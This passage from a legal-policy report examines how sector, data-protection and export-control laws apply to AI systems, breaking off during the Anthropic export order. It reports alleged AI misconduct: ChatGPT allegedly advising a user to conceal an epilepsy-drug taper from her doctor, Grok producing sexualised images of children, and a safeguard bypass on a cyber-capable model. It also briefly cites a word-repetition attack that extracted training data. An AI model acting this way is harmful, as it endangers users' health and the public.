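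The general assistant could easily do the most damage of the three, since it probably has far more users and some of them are very ill. The rule has a sensible basis, because people rely more on a product that claims to diagnose them, and the FDA could not review every encyclopedia and search engine. But unlike an encyclopedia, the general assistant responds to an individual user's symptoms. Products for hospitals can also fall outside FDA review. Pieces Technologies, which settled with Texas over its advertised error rate, sold a tool for summarising patients' records, a use that often needs no FDA authorisation.

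### Suits over practising medicine without a licence

State licensing laws could avoid the problem of intended use, because they apply to anyone who diagnoses or treats people, whatever the product's label says. Bowen Wan's parents relied on this idea when they sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco on October 27, 2026. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that they allege ChatGPT effectively practised medicine without a licence when it designed a schedule for taking their daughter off her epilepsy drug.

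Wan, 31, lived in Seattle and took 400 milligrams of the epilepsy drug lamotrigine a day. After Amazon told her it was eliminating her job, she worried that the drug was affecting her speech and would hurt her in interviews. According to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026), the complaint alleges that ChatGPT gave her a plan in January for cutting the dose to zero over about 25 days. It allegedly advised her not to tell her doctor and praised her for declining a blood test that would have measured the drug. According to WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026), ChatGPT also allegedly sped up the reductions and described her symptoms as part of recovery. She died around February 12 of what the medical examiner called sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

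The advice to hide the plan may be better evidence for the family than the schedule. The drug's FDA label, EconoTimes notes, calls for stopping in stages over at least two weeks, and the original plan was slower than that. But a doctor would also have watched for seizures and could have reversed course. OpenAI says Wan used an older version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. It retired that model, GPT-4o, on February 13.

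Other plaintiffs had already made the licensing argument. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* describes a lawsuit over a young man's death. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT recommended doses of recreational drugs. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* covers a similar claim about mental health treatment. In July 2026 Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor, sued over advice to rest in a recliner instead of seeking care. He alleges that the immobility probably led to blood clots in both lungs that nearly killed him.

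Winters' complaint against OpenAI shows how the theory works. California forbids anyone without a medical certificate from diagnosing or treating patients. Under the state's evidence code, a court presumes that a defendant was careless if it broke a statute and so caused the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent, to the kind of person it was meant to protect. If that presumption applied, OpenAI would have to prove that it had taken due care, whereas in an ordinary negligence case Winters would have to prove that it had not.

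OpenAI could point out that the licensing statute refers to treating the sick "in this state", while Winters lives in Florida and Wan lived in Washington. It is also unclear whether a company practises medicine when its software writes about somebody's symptoms. Medical books don't need a licence, but unlike software, they can't revise a patient's dose in response to her seizures. Since October 2025, OpenAI's usage policies have barred people from using its models for tailored medical advice unless a licensed professional is involved. Plaintiffs could cite that rule as an admission that such advice needs a licence.

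Winters also relies on an AI-specific statute, which forbids AI systems from implying that a licensed professional is giving the advice. It took effect in January 2026, six months after his embolism, so it probably can't help him. Wan's alleged conversations about stopping her drug began two weeks after the statute took effect.

Wan's parents want the court to order changes to ChatGPT's safeguards on medical advice. In the overdose case, Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* quotes a demand that OpenAI pause ChatGPT Health until scientific testing and independent oversight show that it is safe. An order like that would come close to FDA review, with a judge in the agency's place. The licensing theory could also affect deployers. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* advises hospitals and clinics to check whether their AI tools diagnose patients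 or recommend treatments.

### Vehicles: self-certification and recall

Car manufacturers certify for themselves that each model meets federal safety standards, including those for brakes and airbags, and can then sell it without an equivalent of FDA approval. At the end of 2024, no federal standard measured how well software drove. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) acts mainly after sale, by investigating defects. If a defect creates an unreasonable risk, the manufacturer must notify owners and fix it for free, and NHTSA can order a recall if the company refuses.

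In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly every one it had sold in the United States. Its Autopilot system steers and controls speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. After investigating for more than two years, NHTSA concluded that the system did not do enough to stop drivers from misusing it. Tesla disagreed but sent the cars a software update with more prominent warnings and a lockout for drivers who repeatedly ignored them.

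NHTSA treated drivers' inattention as foreseeable and the weak safeguards against it as a defect, even though Tesla had told drivers to pay attention. That warning might have protected Tesla under a strict intended-use rule. Under NHTSA's approach, a chatbot developer would have a weak defense if it blamed users for ignoring its terms. The case also shows how slowly regulators can act. By the time NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it had linked foreseeable misuse of Autopilot to at least 13 fatal crashes. It then opened a second inquiry into whether the update worked, because updated cars were still crashing.

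California had more control over Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. California requires permits for testing and operating driverless cars, and on October 24 its Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits. The department said the cars were not safe for public use and the company had misrepresented their safety.

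The suspension took effect at once, without a trial or proof of a defect. Lawmakers wrote the permit rules specifically for self-driving vehicles, so the rules are closer to an AI-specific statute for one industry than to an old law applied to new technology. The federal penalties were for dishonest reporting. Cruise paid NHTSA $1.5 million for omitting the dragging from crash reports and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

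### Whether the consumer product safety statute covers software

The Consumer Product Safety Commission can order recalls of dangerous household goods, and companies must promptly report hazards to it. Its statute covers an "article, or component part thereof" that consumers use at home, at school or for recreation. Software inside a robot vacuum is part of an article, so the commission can act against the vacuum if a software fault makes the battery overheat.

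The Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 probably does not cover software alone, such as a chatbot app, although no court appears to have decided this. The act defines a consumer product as an "article", which ordinarily means a physical thing. In *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), a federal appeals court held that the same word in a trade statute did not include digital data sent over the internet. A court could read the safety act more broadly because it has a different purpose, but the Consumer Product Safety Commission would take a considerable legal risk if it tried to recall a chatbot. Model weights are even less like the goods Congress had in mind when it passed the act.

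A talking toy is a clearer case because the toy is an article, and an outside laboratory must test children's products before sale. However, the required tests cover hazards such as lead and small parts, not conversation. In November 2025 the consumer group PIRG reported that a teddy bear running on an OpenAI model had discussed sexual fetishes and where to find knives. OpenAI cut off the toymaker's access to its models for breaking its usage rules, which it could do only because it hosted the model.

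### Reasons for refusing credit

A lender in the United States normally has 30 days to tell an applicant that it has refused credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, it must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for the reasons. These must be the reasons that led to the decision. A circular that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew in 2025 had explained that a lender using AI could not just pick the closest reason on a sample form. The regulation that the circular interpreted already required accurate reasons.

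A lender using a traditional scorecard can easily identify the main reason for refusing an applicant. If the applicant scores 40 points below successful applicants on debt and 5 points below them on length of employment, the main reason is debt. A neural network combines hundreds of inputs that affect one another, and different methods of measuring each input's contribution can produce different answers. A language model will readily generate a convincing reason for a refusal, but the lender can't assume that the reason is true.

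The reasons a lender must give can also expose a bad model. Brennen and colleagues mention lending data that have little to do with credit, such as an applicant's email domain or the time of day they shop. A lender that relied on such data would have to say so, and might choose another model to avoid the embarrassment. A lender that breaks the rule can owe actual damages and, in an individual suit, up to $10,000 in punitive damages.

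### *Mobley v. Workday*

Federal employment law forbids intentional discrimination and some hiring methods that unintentionally screen out a protected group. Suppose a tool advances 60 of every 100 white applicants and 40 of every 100 Black applicants. The second rate is two-thirds of the first, below the four-fifths that federal guidelines have long used as a warning sign. The employer must then show that the tool measures something the job requires. No one has to approve the tool beforehand, but an employer that hasn't tested it may have no defence.

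In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants are suing the company that supplied the screening software. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's software discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). He had applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

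Employment discrimination statutes bind employers and their agents. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss Mobley v. Workday, a suit alleging that Workday's applicant-screening software discriminated against job seekers. She held that Workday could be an agent if employers had delegated to it the traditional job of rejecting candidates. She contrasted the software with a spreadsheet, which an employer might also use to sort applicants but which takes no part in deciding whom to hire. She rejected a separate theory that Workday was an employment agency. No court has yet found that the software discriminated.

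In May 2025 Lin let applicants over 40 join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 the court again refused to dismiss claims (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (2026)). Claims under California law also remain in the case because Workday has its headquarters in the state (Law360, *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*). The plaintiffs then asked for class status on several grounds, including race (Dayton's BIN 1340, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026)).

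Workday opposed the request on November 10 and asked Lin to break up the age group. In filings described in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that each customer turns on and configures the features, that recruiters decide whom to reject, and that there is no evidence the software ever scored most of the people who joined. If that is right, Lin would have to examine whether Workday acted as an agent for each employer separately, which would make a nationwide class very hard to manage.

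Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that used a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that did not. The similarity proves little, since most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing. A better comparison would test whether older applicants did worse than younger ones at the employers that used the features. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained does not record it. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

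### Which duties reach the developer of a general model

Most of these duties fall on whoever puts a model to a regulated use. For example, the lender must write the refusal notice, and the taxi company must hold the permit. If a start-up builds a diagnostic tool on someone else's general model, the start-up is the device manufacturer and must take the tool through the FDA's process. The agency's registration rules exempt companies that only supply components.

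A developer takes on the same duties when it enters the regulated market. If OpenAI advertised ChatGPT Health as a way to detect disease, the FDA could demand evidence from OpenAI directly. NHTSA treats driving software as vehicle equipment even when a company sells it separately from the car. In 2016 the agency asked the start-up Comma.ai for safety information about a device that would let ordinary cars steer themselves on motorways. The founder cancelled the product and, a month later, published the software for free.

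*Mobley* could apply to a developer that sells its own recruiting agent, because employers would be delegating decisions to that developer much as they allegedly did to Workday. It would be harder to apply to a developer whose model only runs inside Workday's product. The employer did not choose that developer and may not know its name, so an applicant would have to show that Workday had delegated screening to it. The unlicensed-medicine suits involve the developer more directly, because OpenAI both trained ChatGPT and offered it to the patient.

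Sector rules also affect developers through their customers. A company seeking FDA authorisation has to show that the system it tested is the one it will sell, which is difficult if the system uses a hosted model that the developer can change at any time. The company can demand a fixed version by contract, or it can download an open-weight model and run it on its own servers, where only the company can change it. In the second case, the model's developer has no obligations to the FDA, and the company has to test the model it downloaded.

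## European data protection and online platform rules

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, applies whenever a company processes information about identifiable people, whatever the product is for. A developer can avoid most sector rules by offering its model for general use, but not the GDPR. Training a language model on web pages usually counts as processing, and so does storing what users type. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive provides for compensation after an injury, but a data protection regulator can stop a company before anyone is hurt. Italy's regulator did this to ChatGPT in 2023, four months after its launch.

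### What the GDPR requires before a release

The GDPR binds the controller, meaning the company that decides why and how to use personal data. A developer and a deployer can both be controllers for the same model. Under Article 3, the law also covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU.

Under Article 6 of the GDPR, a controller needs a legal basis for everything it does with personal data. Consent is one, but a developer can't ask everyone whose name appears on the web, so most rely on "legitimate interests". To use this basis, the developer must have a lawful aim, the processing must be necessary for that aim, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it. Article 5(2) makes the controller responsible for proving that it complies. A regulator can therefore object if a developer cannot show that it chose a legal basis before it began training, even if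 a suitable one was available.

Article 35 comes closest to a duty to examine a model before release. If processing is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms, the controller must first write an impact assessment that describes the processing, the risks and the planned safeguards. Normally nobody has to approve the assessment. But if a high risk would remain despite the safeguards, Article 36 requires the controller to consult the regulator before processing starts, and the regulator has up to 14 weeks to respond.

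Britain kept a version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. In October 2023 its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), issued a preliminary notice against Snap because it suspected the company had launched its My AI chatbot without properly assessing the risks to children. Snap revised its assessment, and the ICO closed the case in May 2024 without ordering Snap to take the chatbot offline.

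Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR lets a regulator stop a service by limiting or banning its data processing, temporarily or permanently. Italy's regulator did not need a court's permission or evidence that anyone had lost money to use this power. Article 83 also allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On March 20, 2023, a data breach at ChatGPT involved users' conversations and subscribers' payment details, as AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023) reported. Ten days later, the president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an emergency order under Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR. The breach drew the regulator's attention, but the order also covered the product's design. In its later decision, the Garante (2024) recalled that ChatGPT had given false information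 about people and had no age filter, although OpenAI meant it for users over 13, so younger children might see answers unsuited to their development.

The order temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI complied by blocking users there. Read literally, the order also covered people in Italy whose details were already in the training data, and blocking users had no effect on that data.

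On April 11 the Garante agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met a list of conditions, most of them by the end of the month. Garante's *ChatGPT*, the press release announcing the offer, lists a privacy notice, rights for users and non-users, and a legal basis for training. The regulator would not let OpenAI use its contract with users as that basis, so OpenAI had to rely on consent or legitimate interests.

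ChatGPT returned to Italy on April 28. By then, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), OpenAI had published a privacy notice, let people opt out of having their data used for training, and introduced an age check. Returning users only had to confirm that they were at least 18, or at least 13 with a parent's consent. OpenAI said it could not correct false information about people, so it offered to delete it. Within four weeks, the order had changed the terms on which Italians used ChatGPT, but none of the conditions required OpenAI to test or retrain the model.

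### The €15 million fine and the Court of Rome

In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. The Garante found that OpenAI had failed to report the data breach to it, had not shown a legal basis for training, had explained its use of data poorly, and had no system for checking ages. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly twenty times the company's Italian revenue for the period, according to ThePrint.

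A judge of the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the city's court of first instance, annulled the whole decision on March 18, 2026. She accepted the first of OpenAI's ten grounds, that the Garante was the wrong regulator, and did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law.

Under Article 56 of the GDPR, the regulator in the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had created an Irish subsidiary six days before Italy's emergency order, but Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) did not recognise it as the company's EU establishment until February 15, 2024. Italy's regulator, the Garante, argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date. The judge held that a pending case must move to the lead regulator unless a final decision has already been made, and the Garante had decided nine months too late.

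ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) expects the DPC to take up the underlying allegations. No appeal by the Garante had surfaced by early December 2026. According to Cross-Border Data Forum, the fine had been the only final GDPR decision about ChatGPT's launch, although regulators in Spain, Poland, France and several German states had also opened investigations.

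The ruling makes a repeat of Italy's 2023 order harder, though still possible. Article 66 lets any national regulator take urgent measures to protect people in its own country, but those measures expire after three months at most. To keep measures against OpenAI in place for longer, Italy's regulator would have to persuade Ireland's regulator or the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national regulators sit.

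### DeepSeek and the limits of a national block

The Chinese developer DeepSeek had no recognised EU establishment, so Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, could act without going through a lead regulator. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek's R1 model became popular worldwide, the Garante asked what data the company collected, where it stored the data and how it had trained its models. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On January 30 the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data.

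In March 2026, the Cross-Border Data Forum described the ban on DeepSeek as still in force. OpenAI had returned in a month because it negotiated, while DeepSeek had denied that the regulator had authority over it. The comparison suggests that these orders work partly because the banned company wants to come back.

DeepSeek had also published R1's weights, and the order could not undo that. An Italian business could run the model on its own servers without sending DeepSeek any data. The business would be responsible for its own use of personal data but would not be breaking the order. Running the model this way addresses concerns about prompts reaching China, but not concerns about what the model can do.

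### How Ireland delayed Bard, Meta AI and Grok's training

Many large American technology companies have their EU headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) supervises them. Its interventions before 2025 produced no fines for AI training, but they affected several releases.

Google planned to launch its chatbot Bard in the EU in June 2023, three months after launching it in the United States and Britain. It postponed the launch after the DPC announced that it had received neither a detailed briefing nor an impact assessment. It launched Bard in July with clearer explanations and more user controls, and agreed to report back to the DPC after three months. The DPC never issued a formal ban, and Google presumably delayed the launch to avoid a dispute over whether it had met Article 35.

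Meta's delay lasted much longer. In June 2024, after talks with the DPC, it paused a plan to train its models on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe. Meta had intended to rely on legitimate interests and let people object. It then held back its Meta AI assistant, which it said would be second-rate without local data. Meta released the assistant in the EU in March 2025 and began training on European posts that May. By the time training began, Cross-Border Data Forum reports, Meta had improved its notices and objection forms, removed some identifying details from the data and added filters to the model's output.

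In August 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked the country's High Court for an urgent order to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot made by its sister company xAI. X suspended the processing within days and made the commitment permanent in September. According to Cross-Border Data Forum, no lead regulator had used such powers over AI before. X did not have to withdraw Grok, and the case ended without a ruling on whether the training had been lawful.

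All three companies changed their plans because a regulator asked questions they could not quickly answer. Even a few weeks' delay may harm a company more than a fine if its competitors are moving quickly. The weakness of this approach is that it produces no decision to guide later developers.

### When a model itself contains personal data

After the dispute with Meta, the DPC asked the European Data Protection Board whether a trained model is itself personal data. The Hamburg regulator had argued in July 2024 that a language model stores no personal data. But models can memorise parts of their training data. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues got ChatGPT to output real people's contact details by prompting it to repeat a single word forever.

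The Board rejected Hamburg's general position in Opinion 28/2024, adopted that December. Under its test, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract the data directly from the model or that a user's prompts would produce it, on purpose or by accident. Regulators must consider every method that anyone is reasonably likely to use. The developer has to document why its model passes.

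How a developer releases a model can therefore affect the model's legal status. A model that only a few employees can use faces fewer extraction attempts than one open to the public. Publishing the weights exposes the model to attacks the developer cannot see or block, so an open-weight model may need stronger evidence of anonymity than the same model behind a filter.

The opinion also covers models that a developer trained unlawfully. If the model still contains personal data, a company that deploys it should make appropriate checks on how the developer obtained it. If the model is truly anonymous, the unlawful training does not make its later use unlawful. Regulators can order a developer to erase the training data or, as a last resort, the model, much as the Federal Trade Commission has done in settlements.

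The opinion is guidance and does not bind courts, although they may give it considerable weight. The Tribunale di Roma called an earlier Board opinion soft law but relied largely on it to annul a €15 million fine.

### The Grok images of January 2026

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, including children, and it posted the results publicly. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated that number from a sample, so it is better read as an estimate than a minimum.

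Governments outside Europe acted first. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok around January 10, and California's attorney general demanded on January 16 that xAI stop producing such images. By then X had announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures to show real people in revealing clothing, and that only paying subscribers could create or edit images with it. Security Affairs' *Irish regulator probes X after Grok allegedly generated sexual images of children* quotes X's explanation that payment would help hold abusers accountable. The announcement came before most of the formal European investigations, and it is hard to tell which threat persuaded X to make these changes.

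Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on January 5 and opened an investigation a week later under the Online Safety Act 2023. The act requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, including before a significant change to the service, and to take proportionate steps to keep such content away from users. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, and in serious cases can ask a court to block a site.

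These duties depend on users sharing content with one another. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by Grok's separate app, because a private exchange with a chatbot that does not search the web mostly falls outside the act. It could only consider whether the app needed age checks for pornography. If the model digitally undressed a woman in an image, Ofcom's power over that image would therefore depend on whether the model produced it publicly or in a private chat.

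According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the regulator had not issued even a provisional finding against X by October 14, nine months into the case. Ofcom had found that some accounts could reach pornography on X without proving their age, and X fixed the fault. Ofcom then dropped that part of the inquiry, at least for the time being, to concentrate on illegal content.

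The European Commission opened its own case against X on January 26 under the Digital Services Act, which places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Articles 34 and 35 require these platforms to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. They must also assess those risks before deploying any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) states that the investigation covers whether X did this assessment for Grok and sent it to the Commission before deployment.

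This duty applies before release, and the law that imposes it is not specific to AI. However, it would not have covered Grok on a website with few users, and it requires X to assess the feature but does not make it wait for permission. X appears to have read the duty narrowly. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. That seems right for the Grok account that replied to users under their own posts.

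The Commission had not announced a result in its Grok case by early December. Even preliminary findings can take years. The Commission issued its preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements on December 3, in a case that began in April 2024 (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). At that pace, preliminary findings on Grok would arrive in the second half of 2028. Politics may slow the case further. In September the US Justice Department backed X's court challenge to an earlier €120 million fine, which concerned matters such as its blue checkmarks rather than Grok (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

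Data protection law has fewer gaps here, because editing a photograph of an identifiable person is processing whether or not anyone shares the result. Macfarlanes' *X marks the spot* describes it as arguably the more straightforward route, partly for this reason and partly because the legal questions are familiar. The ICO opened investigations into X and xAI on February 3, covering how they developed and deployed Grok. The DPC opened an inquiry into X two weeks later. GRC Report's *Ireland Steps Into Expanding European Probe of Grok & AI-Generated Harm* (2026) lists the inquiry's scope as Articles 5, 6, 25 and 35 of the GDPR, so X will have to show what impact assessment it made. No outcome from either regulator had surfaced by early December 2026.

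Neither regulator is known to have ordered Grok's image tools offline, although Italy had ordered ChatGPT offline over much less serious harm. X's restrictions may have made an emergency order harder to justify. French prosecutors pursued a criminal investigation, in which police searched X's Paris offices in February.

Since December 2, 2026, a new rule in the EU's AI Act has also banned systems for making non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) explains that providers must have adequate safeguards against such images before they put a system on the EU market. That is clearer than anything the GDPR requires of an image generator. But NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reported the next day that nine of the ten most popular "nudification" sites were still accessible.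 Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another law or should have enforced the ones it had. Anonymous websites can ignore either law, but for X, which has offices, revenue and a known regulator in Europe, enforcement looks like the larger problem.

### Privacy powers used for safety

Critics of the ChatGPT order thought Italy had stretched a privacy law to decide whether a country could use a new technology. Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, called the order disproportionate. In the critics' view, a regulator should not use an emergency power over personal data to decide how truthful a chatbot must be or which children may use it.

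The objection is weak on legal basis and privacy notices, which the GDPR requires of any company. A Cross-Border Data Forum article questioned the size of the fine but described the findings as difficult to contest. The objection is stronger on age checks. The Garante first accused OpenAI of breaching Article 8, on children's consent, but its final decision based the age-check violations on Articles 24 and 25, which impose general duties to adopt appropriate measures and do not mention age verification. American states suing over children's data can cite a statute written for that purpose. No court has ruled on the Garante's reading, because the Rome case ended on the question of who could decide it.

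How much these powers protect safety depends on whether the danger comes from using someone's data. It did with the Grok images, where the injury was the misuse of a woman's photograph. Age checks may also keep some children away from a chatbot that would harm them. But if a model helps a criminal make a poison, the victim's data may not be involved. An impact assessment under Article 35 could mention that risk, since the GDPR's preamble recognises that processing can lead to physical harm. However, a regulator would struggle to show that the processing of personal data had caused the harm. A developer with a sound legal basis, a clear privacy notice and a working age check could satisfy the GDPR and still release a model that explains how to make a nerve agent.

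## Export controls on models and on access to them

Export controls, unlike the GDPR, deal with dangerous technology directly. The US government can forbid a company to export an item because of what the item does or who might get it, and a company that needs a licence must get it before exporting. At the end of 2024, these rules required almost nothing of a developer releasing a general-purpose model. Less than eighteen months later, a letter issued under the same rules led Anthropic to switch off two models for all customers worldwide.

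### How the export rules work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations cover goods, software and "technology", roughly the information needed to develop, produce or use something. They apply to nearly all such items in the United States, to American products abroad, and to some foreign products made with American technology.

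An exporter starts by looking for its product on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The entry shows which destinations require a licence. A product that matches no entry is classified as EAR99 and can usually be exported without a licence. The exporter must still check its destination, recipient and intended use, because licence requirements also apply to embargoed countries, blacklisted companies and certain uses, such as making chemical weapons.

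An export is normally a shipment or transmission out of the country. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts, and the regulations treat this "deemed export" as an export to that person's home country. A chip maker in Texas may need a licence before it lets a Chinese engineer on a work visa read its manufacturing instructions. It does not need one if the engineer has a green card, because permanent residents are not foreign persons under the rules. The deemed export rule does not cover object code, the machine-readable form in which companies distribute most software.

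Section 734.7 removes published technology and software from the regulations altogether. Material counts as published once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, for example from a website open to everyone. A few exceptions apply, chiefly to some encryption software, but an author generally does not need BIS's permission before publishing.

In 2024 the maximum civil penalty for an export control violation was about $365,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. BIS did not have to prove that the exporter knew it was breaking the rules. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

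BIS can also impose a licence requirement on one company by sending it an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and without public comment. It used such a letter in 2022 to stop Nvidia selling its most advanced chips to China. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that Nvidia received more of these letters in 2025.

### Open weights, closed weights and hosted access in 2024

A developer that published its weights in 2024 could rely on section 734.7, which excluded the file from the regulations once anyone could download it. A laboratory in Shanghai could then take a copy as freely as one in Ohio. Some open-weight licences restrict how people may use a model, but most of these models probably still qualified because section 734.7 is about restrictions on passing material on. The exclusion applies however dangerous the material is, unless it is classified or comes under the State Department's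 separate rules for arms.

Closed weights were subject to the regulations, but the control list had no entry for them, so most would have been classified as EAR99. A developer could store its weights on a server in Ireland or give them to a French researcher in San Francisco without a licence, though it could not send them to Iran or to a blacklisted Chinese company.

Hosted access seemed not to count as an export. In 2009 BIS advised that a company renting out computing power over the internet was providing a service, because it sent the customer no controlled software or technology. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that companies relied widely on this opinion and two later ones, from 2011 and 2014, and that all three remain on the bureau's website. Treasury sanctions, a separate body of law, did restrict services to countries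 such as Iran.

Treating access as a service did not put it entirely outside the export rules. Section 744.6 of the regulations forbids Americans to knowingly support certain foreign weapons programmes and military intelligence agencies, even by providing a service. A developer that knew a Chinese military intelligence unit was using its chatbot could therefore have broken the rules without exporting anything. But the section requires knowledge, and a developer that offers a model to the public knows very little about most of its users.

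### The 2025 control on closed weights

In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added model weights to the export control list for the first time. The new entry, ECCN 4E091, covered the closed weights of models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to export these weights to any country, with exceptions for many companies from close allies.

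The bureau chose to control weights because they are the hardest part of a model to reproduce. Other developers can often read about a model's architecture or work it out, but training new weights takes an enormous cluster of chips. The bureau also judged that storing a model abroad, even in a friendly country, adds some risk of theft. When reviewing an application, officials would have considered the destination, the model's performance and the security measures the recipient had accepted. A developer that wanted to run its best model in an Indian company's data centre might have had to prove that the building and its network were secure, but it would not have had to show that the model refused to help with weapons.

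The entry did not cover open weights, because published material was already outside the regulations. It also excluded closed models less powerful than the best open one, because controlling them would have achieved little. A developer with a model above the threshold therefore needed a licence to store a copy in a guarded building abroad, but not to publish the weights for everyone. BIS defended the exclusion of open weights by arguing that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks at the time. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, gives the more practical reason that nobody can contain weights after publication. Although this is a good reason not to pursue existing copies, it doesn't justify letting a developer publish its next model without review.

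The threshold was an imperfect measure of danger because it was based on the number of operations used in training. A small model trained on biological data could be more dangerous than a much larger one that writes marketing copy.

No developer had to comply with the rule. Its main compliance date was May 15, 2025, and two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, until the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) repealed it on November 19, 2026.

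### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share one underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations for defensive work.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered Canadians in Toronto, students on visas in Boston and Anthropic's foreign staff. Lutnick warned that violations would bring "prompt criminal and civil penalties".

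The order left Anthropic free to serve Americans, but the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that, according to a source close to the company, officials had given it 90 minutes to withdraw its newest model. A member of Parliament she quotes said British hospitals and companies had lost access too. European politicians renewed their calls for AI systems that Washington could not turn off.

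Lutnick cited two authorities. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, covers emerging technologies essential to national security. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) quotes an expert who believed that Commerce had never used this power before. The second, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, lets BIS require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

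### How serious the risk was

The government acted after researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers of computing power, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with senior officials. According to White House adviser David Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the control when he refused. Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

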